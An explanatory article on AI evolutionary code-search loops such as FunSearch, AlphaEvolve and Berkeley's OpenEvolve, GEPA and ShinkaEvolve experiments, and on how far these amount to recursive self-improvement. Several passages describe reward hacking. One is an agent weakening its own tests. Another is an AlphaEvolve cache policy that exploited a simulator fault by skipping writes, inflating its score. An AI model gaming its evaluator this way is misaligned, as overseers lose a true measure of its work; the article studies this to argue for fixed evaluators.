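# When AI agents can improve engineering systems through verifiable feedback, and the limits of recursive self-improvement

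## What a feedback loop needs, and what counts as self-improvement

An AI agent can improve a piece of engineering by trial and error. It proposes a change to a design, a computer runs the changed design and measures how well it performs, and the agent keeps the change if the result improves. Agents now work this way on the schedulers that share out jobs among computers, on low-level processor code, on chip layouts and on other AI agents. Engineers have always tuned things by trial, but now a language model (a program that learned from a great deal of text, including code, to produce more of it) can write thousands of changes without a person thinking up each one. This raises the practical question of which problems suit the method. AI systems are also pieces of engineering, which raises the older question of whether using AI to improve AI makes each further improvement easier.

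*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word *agent* only for a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The *harness* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that determines when to stop. An *evaluator* turns a proposed design into a score or a verdict. It may be a test suite, a simulator, a proof checker or another model acting as judge. Feedback is *verifiable* when it comes from running or checking the design and does not depend on the opinion of the agent that proposed it.

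### From proof to testing

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But the machine also needs a way to check that its new design is better, a step the argument leaves out.

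*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest standard for self-improvement, requiring the machine to prove that a change is an improvement before making it. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function (a formula for its expected success). One part of the program works on problems, while the other searches only for proofs that making a particular rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. As long as the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility.

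Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore every rewrite of itself that it cannot prove is an improvement, as he acknowledges. Some good rewrites have no proof, because any sound formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Kurt Gödel found in 1931. Many more have proofs that would take too long to find. Engineers can rarely prove that a change to a scheduler will help, so they try it on some jobs and check the results.

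*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that paired a language model with a program that scored the model's output, and kept what scored well. FunSearch did less than the Gödel machine was designed to do, because it improved only the programs it wrote, while the language model stayed frozen throughout.

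### The loop

Stripped down, the procedure is this:

```
best       = starting_design
best_score = evaluate(best)

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = agent.propose(best, earlier_results)
    score     = evaluate(candidate)      # run it and measure it
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score     # keep
    # otherwise discard the candidate

return best
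```

One of FunSearch's problems, online bin packing, shows what goes into each line. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must immediately place each in a bin, aiming to use few bins. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The researchers wrote the `evaluate` function, which packs sample items and counts the bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. They also wrote a skeleton program that lacked only the function for ranking the bins, which the model had to write. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, the lower-scoring one first, and the model wrote the next. FunSearch discarded versions that ran too long or gave invalid output and stored the rest with their scores.

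The pseudocode keeps a single champion, which can get stuck at a design that no small change improves. FunSearch used *evolutionary search*, keeping a pool of programs on separate "islands" so that it had other places to start from. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each from a strong program on a surviving one.

The rules that came out of this put an item in a nearly full bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left a useful amount of room. On the standard test set with the largest problems they used 2.47% more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 4.94% for best fit. Those problems had played no part in the search, which makes this a *held-out test*: the loop had run on smaller problems that the researchers generated separately. Wasted bins in a simulation are still only a *proxy score*, a cheap measurement in place of the outcome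 that someone wants, such as a data centre that gets by with fewer machines. (AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, took the loop into Google's real data centres.)

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their method worked best with a fast evaluator, a graded score and a problem in which one part could change while the rest stayed fixed. A graded score helps because a bare pass or fail doesn't show which of two failures came closer to passing. Speed matters because the results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Spread over the 150 evaluators that the team typically ran, a million tests would take under five days at one minute each, but 18 years at one day each.

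They assume in their list that the score accurately measures performance. An agent with write access to its own tests can raise its score by weakening them. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a fault in the evaluator instead of doing the task better. Researchers throughout this field therefore insist on a *fixed evaluator* that the agent cannot change during the loop. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for the evaluator that checks the final claim. The improvement procedure must be unable to read, train on or modify that evaluator's tasks. That seems right, because an agent that has seen the answers can score well without changing the tasks or getting better at them.

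### How a kept gain can be an illusion

Even an evaluator that nobody has tampered with can give misleading results, because most measurements are noisy. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program whose measured speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1%. The agent writes 100 variants, none of which has any real effect. Most will measure within about 1% of the true speed, but the one with the highest score will look about 2.5% faster because it had the largest measurement error in its favor.

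*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proves this as a theorem. If a loop scores a starting system and 99 useless proposals once each, with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. The loop accepts a proposal when its score is the highest so far. The second score has a one-in-two chance of this, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. An observer would therefore see about four apparent improvements, although the system is no better than at the start. With a thousand useless proposals, the loop accepts 6.5 changes on average, and the false gain grows to about 3.2 standard deviations.

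If the winner and the starting system are measured again on tasks that had no part in the choice, the expected difference is zero, since luck does not carry over. Averaging four measurements of every variant halves the noise, and so halves the phantom gain, but takes four times as much testing. Another check is to run the same loop with shuffled scores and see how much "progress" still appears. Real loops do not follow the theorem exactly. When every variant is tested on the same tasks, their errors tend to be correlated, and if the correlation were perfect, the loop would accept nothing. The 2.5% is best read as a reference point for how large a gain has to be before it deserves attention.

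Picking the best of many attempts can still be reasonable. FunSearch also searched for cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid that wraps round at its edges, with no three points in a line. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any then known. A computer can count the points and check every line exactly, so the result is valid however few runs found it. With a noisy evaluator, the best score might only reflect noise.

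Apart from noise, gains can also shrink because a change may really help on the tasks inside the loop but do little for others. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) improved agent harnesses through repeated edits, gaining up to 14.1 points on the tasks that guided the edits but at most 4.7 points on five benchmarks of other kinds. This gap appeared even though RRSI is designed to prevent such over-fitting, by limiting how many edits a proposal may bundle and using a critic to screen out tricks specific to one benchmark.

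Testing on new tasks does not protect against a grader with a consistent bias. If a model acting as judge scores long answers higher, the loop will learn to write long answers, and the same judge will score them just as high on new questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the final test overstates the true gain by the growth in the bias multiplied by the fraction of that bias the final grader shares. Even a judge from another company may share much of it.

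### Product, agent and improver

Suppose the gain survives all this. It remains to ask what got better, and people often run three different answers together.

In the bin-packing example, a loop that finds a better packing rule improves a product but leaves the agent that wrote the rule unchanged. If a change to the harness gives the agent a tool that replays its worst packings, and it writes better rules from then on, the agent has improved. But whatever proposed, tested and kept that change may be no better at its job than before. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *improver*. *Recursive self-improvement*, in the sense that matters for Good's argument, requires the improver to get better as a result of the system's own changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a kept change alters how the next improvement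 comes about. That is a useful first test but a weak one, since a change can alter the improver without making it better.

The distinction blurs for agents that write code, because an agent's harness is code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) does not count designs in which one agent edits another as self-improvement. Its agent edits itself, in the hope that better coding will lead to better self-editing, so that gains compound. The hope is reasonable, but it is an empirical claim that could be false. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent that gets better at tasks may not get better at producing further improvements.

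A rising score does not prove that the improver is getting better. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, systems A and B both score zero, but B is easier to fix, so any improver will raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, even though the two are equally good. It is just as easy to overlook an improver that is getting better, because its gains can shrink as the system nears the maximum score.

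A swap test compares an earlier improver with a later one by giving both the same starting system and the same budget, then testing the resulting systems on held-out tasks. To show that gains compound, a researcher would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the later improver's advantage grows.

Few researchers run the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final product on tasks that were not used for selection, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, but only four of them compared an earlier improver with a later one from identical starting points at a matched budget. An AI assistant did the first pass of classifying the studies and somewhat overcounted the tests. In a random sample that people classified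 by hand, the first two figures fell to 45% and 14%. A claim that hasn't been tested may still be true, but it lacks evidence.

### Who makes the changes, and who sets the standard

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) offers a way to classify all these systems by whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent and whether the standard that measures the agent is grounded outside the agent.

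A classical scheme in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, alternates between measuring how good a strategy is and adjusting it. Both the rule for adjusting and the basis for measuring are outside the agent. FunSearch also keeps the improving mechanism outside, since its model is frozen and people wrote its search procedure and `evaluate` function. Yuan counts a system as recursive self-improvement once that mechanism moves inside the agent. Because this criterion concerns where the parts are, a system can meet it as soon as it is built and still fail every swap test.

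The second question is whether the standard for improvement stays grounded outside the system. Yuan calls a system *anchored* when it does, and uses *goal drift* when that grounding weakens and *fully self-referential* when it is lost. The Gödel machine can rewrite itself, but it starts out anchored because its designers supply the utility function, and it must prove that its first rewrite is worthwhile by that function. An agent that rewrites both its own code and its own tests has no such anchor, so its scores could keep rising indefinitely without anyone being able to tell what the rise meant.

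Writers disagree about how much of this to require before calling self-improvement "recursive." The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires that a system also improve its own evaluator, so that later rounds face a harder test that the system still cannot cheat, and it finds no public system that does so. That definition seems too strict, since an improver could get steadily better against an unchanging test. But *open-ended self-improvement*, meaning recursive self-improvement that is not tied to one task or one fixed evaluator, would need this kind of evaluator. In *bounded self-improvement*, a system changes itself and a fixed outside evaluator judges the result. The fixed evaluator makes the gains measurable but also limits them to what it measures. By Chen, Wang and Qu's count, nearly all of their 1,250 papers are about bounded self-improvement.

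## AlphaEvolve: algorithms for Google's data centres, chips and model training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same kind of loop as FunSearch, but it can rewrite whole files of code in any programming language rather than one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that it needs thousands of samples from its language models where FunSearch needed millions. Because there are fewer candidates to test, each test can take longer. FunSearch's evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to test each candidate, which is enough to train and test a small neural network.

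### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer supplies a program that works, even if badly, and puts a comment line before and after each part that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the program stays fixed and connects the editable parts to an `evaluate` function. The engineer also writes this function, which returns one or more scores. Because `evaluate` is outside the marked parts, AlphaEvolve cannot change it, but it can still exploit a fault in it.

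AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its pool to improve, and several others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The engineer can add background, such as equations or research papers, and alternative wordings, from which AlphaEvolve picks at random so that the language model's replies vary. A language model can also write some of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a second pool and evolves alongside the programs. Novikov and colleagues call this "meta prompt evolution".

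AlphaEvolve sends the prompt to one of Google's Gemini models. In the 2025 work, the small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash generated many ideas, while the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The model outputs edits, each with a piece of the current code and the text that should replace it. AlphaEvolve applies these edits to create a new candidate.

AlphaEvolve tests candidate programs in stages, starting with a small test that weeds out broken ones. A program moves on to each harder test only if it did well enough in the earlier ones. For qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, the engineer can have another language model add a score, although part of the feedback then comes from a model rather than a measurement.

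Finally, the candidate goes into the pool with its scores. A pool that held only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve combines FunSearch's islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that groups candidates by some feature and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A good short program can therefore stay in the pool alongside a longer one that scores higher, and a later prompt can draw on both.

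To find out which parts matter, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time, a type of experiment called an ablation. Their main test problem was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. They tried five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve:

- one that showed the model the same starting program every time, with no evolution
- one with no background information in the prompt
- one with no meta prompt evolution
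- one that could edit only the formula that the program tries to minimise, and not the full file
- one that used only a small language model

All five did worse than the full system on the same computing budget. On a second problem, fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, the researchers removed only evolution and background information, and both removals again made the results worse. The first version on the list is the most informative, because it shows that AlphaEvolve does more than draw many samples and keep the best. But the researchers ran each setting only three times, and both problems are mathematical, so the relative value of the parts could differ for a scheduler or a chip.

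### Scheduling and kernels: changes that cannot give a wrong answer

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, it can take no more jobs, and the idle processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the formula that ranks the machines for each job. The formula it found is short. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. Then

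```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free scores about −9, because the job would leave 18 processors there with only 2 gigabytes to share.

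The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. The researchers tested the winning formula on more recent data that the search had not used, found that it beat the one in production, and introduced it in all of Google's data centres. Measurements there showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. The formula had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). This is the best supported of AlphaEvolve's engineering results because the final test measured the outcome Google wanted rather than a proxy.

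The risk was also low because Borg first rules out machines that can't run the job, then uses the formula only to rank the rest. A bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Google had considered training a neural network to do the ranking, but a line of arithmetic is much easier to read and debug.

The same kind of protection applied to a *kernel*, a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a specialised chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, and this kernel cuts each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. Tile size affects how fast the kernel runs but not what it calculates. The researchers collected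 matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half in the search and held out the other half for testing.

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google now uses the new rule in production. Novikov and colleagues say the work took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind put the usual effort at weeks.

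### Circuits and compiled code: changes that need checking

Rewriting a circuit is riskier, since a mistake could make a chip calculate wrongly. AlphaEvolve edited the description of an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it did. Its rewrite removed some unnecessary bits. The new circuit had to be verified as correct, and the TPU's designers validated the change before Google included it in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues note that the software that later turns such descriptions into logic gates independently made the same improvement. The finished chip may therefore have gained little or nothing from the rewrite.

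Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is more enthusiastic in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year. He describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next TPUs. The account has no figures for the area or power saved. If Dean meant the same circuit, his praise is hard to reconcile with the fact that ordinary design software also found the change.

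AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for attention, the central calculation in most language models. The evaluator measured the code's running time on graphics processors (GPUs) and compared its output with the original code's on random inputs. Random inputs can miss a rare error, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster. Experts can check one important kernel this way, but having them check thousands would create a bottleneck.

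### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers (those that include the square root of −1) as well as ordinary ones.

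AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. The evaluator ran the program from many random starting points on several matrix sizes, and scored it on the fewest multiplications it found and how often it reached that number. Because the search program works with approximate numbers, the evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half to make sure the method was exact. The search program went through 15 successive changes, and its various versions beat the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. As with FunSearch's cap sets, anyone can check the result exactly.

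Mathematicians already knew of ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but not ones that could be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. The saving grows with each repetition. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 49⁵ multiplications by Strassen's method and 48⁵ by AlphaEvolve's, which is about 10% fewer. This doesn't make a computer 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time, and AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which take more work to multiply than real ones. AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel by changing only its tile sizes, not by using this discovery.

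### The results of May 2026

Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, a job that previously took people months. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the policy determines what to throw out when the cache is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same work. The evaluator was ChampSim, a simulator that replays a recording of a program's instructions and measures how many the processor completes per clock cycle. On recordings of 11 Google workloads, the policy found in two days raised instructions per cycle by 8.2% over the simple rule of throwing out whatever has gone unused the longest, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy.

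The search simulated 20 million instructions, and the final test simulated 75 million from the same 11 workloads. A longer run reduces the chance of a fluke result, but it is a weaker test than a workload the search has never seen. The gain was also measured in simulation, and ChampSim gives no figures for chip area or clock speed, so people had to judge whether the policies were practical to build.

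An earlier run shows how a fixed evaluator can still fail. One policy seemed to beat the best existing one by 3% to 4% on a standard set of programs, in a field where a typical advance is 1% to 3%. But the policy was skipping writes to the cache, which ChampSim does not support. ChampSim contains a check for this, but the compiler removes it from the fast version of the simulator, which the researchers needed because one full simulation could take more than 12 hours. The skipped data was lost instead of going to main memory, so the simulated processor had less work to do. ChampSim never calculates a program's actual results, so the lost data produced no wrong answers that could have revealed the problem.

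The fault was already in the simulator, which AlphaEvolve had not changed. Human users acting in good faith had no reason to exploit the fault. Gupta and colleagues therefore want simulators that are closer to real hardware and much faster, because slow simulation had made it tempting to build without the check. When there is a mathematical specification, a proof checker makes this kind of exploit harder. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) uses that approach to improve algorithms for quantum computers.

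AlphaEvolve also improved Spanner, a Google database. Spanner writes new data to storage and later merges it with older data, so it writes the same data more than once. The ratio of data written to data users asked to store is called *write amplification*. AlphaEvolve cut write amplification by 20% by changing the rules for which data to merge and when. This ratio directly measures a real load on storage, but Google DeepMind did not describe the evaluator or the checks that preceded the change.

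The largest percentage came from electricity grids. Grid operators must set the output of each generator so that supply meets demand cheaply without overloading any line. A neural network can propose settings quickly, but many of its proposals break a physical limit and take a lot of computation to correct. A computer can check those limits by putting the settings into the grid's equations, so the problem suits AlphaEvolve. With AlphaEvolve's help, the share of proposals that respected every limit rose from 14% to over 88%. Settings that respect every limit may still cost more than necessary, however, and Google's *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* describes the benefit to power grids as a potential shown "in simulations".

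Google has since opened AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, who run the evaluator on their own machines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems of the same kind. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), all the performance figures in Google's announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. One customer, JetBrains, reports a less flattering result in *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026). It tried to speed up a heavily optimised part of its programming software, and two of AlphaEvolve's five candidates brought a statistically significant improvement in tests of the software as a whole.

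Writing the evaluator can also take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. The two-day search for a cache policy began only after people had built the simulator, chosen the workloads and written the prompt.

### How much a faster kernel can speed up training

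The 23% and 1% figures for the Gemini kernel can be used to work out how much of the training time it took up. If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

```
new training time = (1 − f) + f/s      (old training time = 1)
```

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The value of *s* depends on what "23%" means, which Novikov and colleagues don't define. They call it a "kernel speedup", which usually means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, so *s* is 1.23. Each run of the kernel then takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. For this to save 1% of all training time, the kernel must have taken up 0.01/0.187, or 5.3%, of that time. But the search was minimising running time, so the researchers might instead mean that the kernel takes 23% less time, in which case its share was 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%.

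Either way, the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5%. The 1% is rounded, but if the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share on the first reading would be between about 3% and 8%, so the possible saving is still small.

Speeding up the same kernel repeatedly could never save more than 5.3% of the original training time, because the kernel accounts for only about that share. If AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster each round, the first round would save 1% of the original training time, the second about 0.8%, and the third about 0.7%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve the other 95% of the work, parts of which may be harder to speed up or test.

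### In what sense this is recursive

Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel as a case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process". The loop is real because Gemini proposes code that makes training cheaper, and Google can then use a later Gemini in AlphaEvolve. The ablations suggest that a stronger Gemini would improve AlphaEvolve, which did worse with only a small model.

The link between a faster kernel and a better Gemini is weak. A faster kernel does not change the trained model, because the same training finishes 1% sooner. The next Gemini benefits only if Google spends the saved time on more training or experiments. Even if it does, and we generously assume that 1% more training lets AlphaEvolve find savings that are 1% larger, a second saving of 1% would become 1.01%. Later Gemini models are much better than Gemini 2.0, but the kernel can account for very little of that.

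Nobody has shown that these savings make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements from one generation of Gemini to the next. Within a single search, meta prompt evolution comes closer to recursive self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve revises some of the instructions that guide its later proposals, and this helped in the ablation. But the language models stay frozen during the search, and people choose the problems, write the evaluators and decide what to deploy. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is therefore recursive in the loose sense that AlphaEvolve helps to build its own successor.

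Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each cycle of the loop takes months. They suggest a more direct approach, training the next Gemini to produce on its own the kind of solutions that AlphaEvolve finds by searching. That would change the model itself, not just the cost of training it, and they expect it would also improve the next AlphaEvolve.

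## Ten computer-systems problems at Berkeley

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has run open-source programs similar to AlphaEvolve on problems from its own field, computer systems, meaning the networks, databases, schedulers and similar software that other programs depend on. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 11 problems, mostly with the OpenEvolve framework. Different students ran the searches with different settings, so the results were hard to compare.

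Two months later, in December, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise under fixed conditions in *Let the Barbarians In*. They tested three frameworks on ten problems with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They did each run three times, with 100 iterations per run. A search took between one and eight hours and cost at most about $30. These figures exclude the researchers' work on the prompts and evaluators, which took from a few hours to a few days per problem.

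### How the three frameworks differ

The three frameworks differ mainly in how they pick the program for the model to improve, called the parent, and in what they require of a new program before keeping it.

OpenEvolve copies AlphaEvolve's basic design. On each island, it sometimes picks a parent from an archive of high-scoring programs and sometimes more freely, to explore. It runs the full test on every new program. It has no separate check for correctness, so the evaluator has to give broken programs a low score.

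*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) began as a tool for improving the written instructions of AI systems. It chooses which program to revise, called the parent, by results on individual test cases. Suppose program A scores 9, 1 and 5 on three cases, B scores 2, 9 and 4, and C scores 7, 7 and 4. C has the best average, but GEPA passes over it because it isn't the best on any case. GEPA picks A twice as often as B, because A leads on two cases and B on one. This keeps programs that do best on particular cases, so that a later program might combine their techniques. The model also receives written feedback, such as error messages, and a new program must beat its parent on a small sample of cases before GEPA runs the full test.

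ShinkaEvolve chooses parents only from programs that pass a correctness check. It favours high scorers and gives a bonus to programs that are unusual or have had few offspring. Every ten iterations, a language model summarises what has worked so far and adds advice to later prompts.

### Averages and best runs

The table shows average scores over three runs for six pairings of a framework with a model. The scores are in different units for each task, and lower is better where marked.

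| Task | Pairings that beat the human design | Best average | Human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | 6 of 6 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| Copying data between clouds (lower is better) | 0 of 6 | 689.9 | 626.2 |
| Balancing load between experts | 1 of 6 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | 6 of 6 | 26.26 | 21.89 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | 6 of 6 | 0.729 | 0.692 |
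| Scheduling database transactions | 6 of 6 | 4,239 | 2,725 |
| Spot instances, one region (lower is better) | 2 of 6 | 95.7 | 101.7 |
| Spot instances, several regions (lower is better) | 6 of 6 | 79.5 | 92.3 |
| Improving a team of AI agents | 0 of 6 | 0.333 | 0.380 |
| Controlling network congestion | 5 of 6 | 115.2 | 69.0 |

At least one pairing beat the human design on eight of the ten tasks, a strong result for $30 a search. The count is somewhat flattering, though, because picking the best of six averages benefits from luck, and because the researchers had to adapt their own baseline for spot instances in several regions, where no published method existed. The October version also included a task on compressing a neural network's weights, where the evolved method did worse than the existing one. The December version left that task out.

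No framework was clearly the best. OpenEvolve had the highest average in ten of the 20 combinations of task and model, GEPA in seven and ShinkaEvolve in four, with one tie counted for both frameworks. Many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

The cloud-copying task is the clearest failure. A program must send data from one cloud region to several others at the lowest transfer cost. It is often cheaper to send one copy to an intermediate region and duplicate it there than to send a separate copy to each destination. The searches found this idea and cut costs by 31% compared with separate copies. But the published method already used it, and the best pairing's average cost was 10% higher than that method's. UC Berkeley's *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* reports that the group's newer frameworks, AdaEvolve and EvoX, cut cloud transfer costs by 41%, but it does not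 name the baseline, so it's unclear whether they beat the human design.

Transaction scheduling shows a different problem, which is that the model may recall a known algorithm rather than discover one. When the scheduler had to commit to an order as it went, OpenEvolve started from random scheduling and arrived at the best published algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably seen in training. When the scheduler could plan a whole batch in advance, OpenEvolve found a method that they rate as 60% better than the published algorithm. The model is less likely to have recalled that method, because the batch case had no published solution.

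### The load balancer

Many large language models contain sub-networks called experts, and only a few experts process each piece of text. Some are used more than others, so the system puts extra copies of the most used ones on other GPUs. As demand shifts, a balancing program must quickly calculate how many copies each expert needs and where they should go.

An open-source program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to do this, and an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds. A program that ShinkaEvolve wrote balanced the load equally well in 1.51 milliseconds, about 13 times faster than the laboratory's. ShinkaEvolve's program sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag, from the first GPU to the last and back again. For example, eight experts with loads from 8 down to 1 would give each of four GPUs a total load of 9. The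 laboratory's program already used a zigzag, so the search mostly found a faster way to carry out a known idea.

The language model itself does not run 13 times faster. The new program saves 18 milliseconds each time the system rebalances, which matters only if it rebalances often. The figure also looks like a best run, since ShinkaEvolve's average score on this task was slightly below the human design's with both models. (The paper's introduction credits the same speedup to OpenEvolve.)

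GEPA's best program for this task used a method that Alexander Hamilton proposed in the 18th century for sharing out seats in the US Congress. Suppose three experts have loads of 50, 30 and 20, and there is room for eight copies in all. Each expert's exact share is its fraction of the total load times eight:

```
expert   load   exact share   whole part   remainder   copies
A         50       4.0            4           0.0         4
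B         30       2.4            2           0.4         2
C         20       1.6            1           0.6         2
```

The whole parts add up to seven, and the last copy goes to the expert with the largest remainder, C. Each copy of A then carries a load of 12.5, each copy of B carries 15, and each copy of C carries 10. If the last copy had gone to B instead, C's only copy would carry 20, and the other copies would have to wait for it. The calculation takes almost no time, so when demand was fairly even, GEPA's program used it instead of searching for the best allocation.

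Cheng and colleagues present this as a sign that language models can borrow ideas from distant fields. That seems right, but the model may have needed help. When they tested the effect of hints on this task, progress stalled after 12 iterations, and the model came up with Hamilton's method after they suggested allocating copies in proportion to load.

### What the savings on spot instances refer to

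Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A job with a deadline should use them as much as possible and switch to normal machines when time runs short. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, keeps the job on a steady schedule. If a job needs ten hours of work within 20 hours, it should have done five hours of work by hour ten. A job that is behind must take any spot instance it can get, even one that will be taken back before the job has finished restarting. The evolved policies track how long spot instances have been lasting and, if there is time to spare, wait for a more stable one.

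The two versions of the study give several figures for the savings, and the December version repeats some of October's in its summary table. They belong to these settings:

| Setting | Version and framework | Average over workloads | Best single workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | October, OpenEvolve, 400 iterations | 7% | 16.7% |
| One region | December, GEPA, 100 iterations | 6% | 35% |
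| Several regions | October, OpenEvolve, 100 iterations | 26% | not given |
| Several regions | December, OpenEvolve, 100 iterations | 17% | not given |

The 35% in the December version's introduction is therefore the result on one workload, and a customer with a typical mix of jobs should expect about 6%. The 17% is probably from a best run as well, because OpenEvolve's three runs with the same model average 12% below the baseline. For one region, the search used 30% of the recorded workloads, and the researchers tested the final policy on all of them, so most of the test data was new. Every policy also had to meet every deadline, which a computer can easily check.

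### Why performance problems suit the loop

Cheng and colleagues give four reasons for choosing computer systems. A computer can measure whether a system has become faster or cheaper. It can usually also check that the system still works, for example that a load balancer has assigned every task. The code to be changed is often short enough for a person to read, and simulators make each test cheap to run. *Let the Barbarians In*, the group's summary for SIGOPS, an association of systems researchers, contrasts these checks with judging an essay, which can be as hard as writing one.

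The second reason adds to FunSearch's list of requirements, but it is sometimes impossible to check whether an answer is correct. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary database queries always return the same result, so a loop that rewrites queries freely has no complete test. Changes that span several parts of a system are also hard for these frameworks, as are problems where each test takes hours of GPU time. An ordinary mathematical solver works better for some problems.

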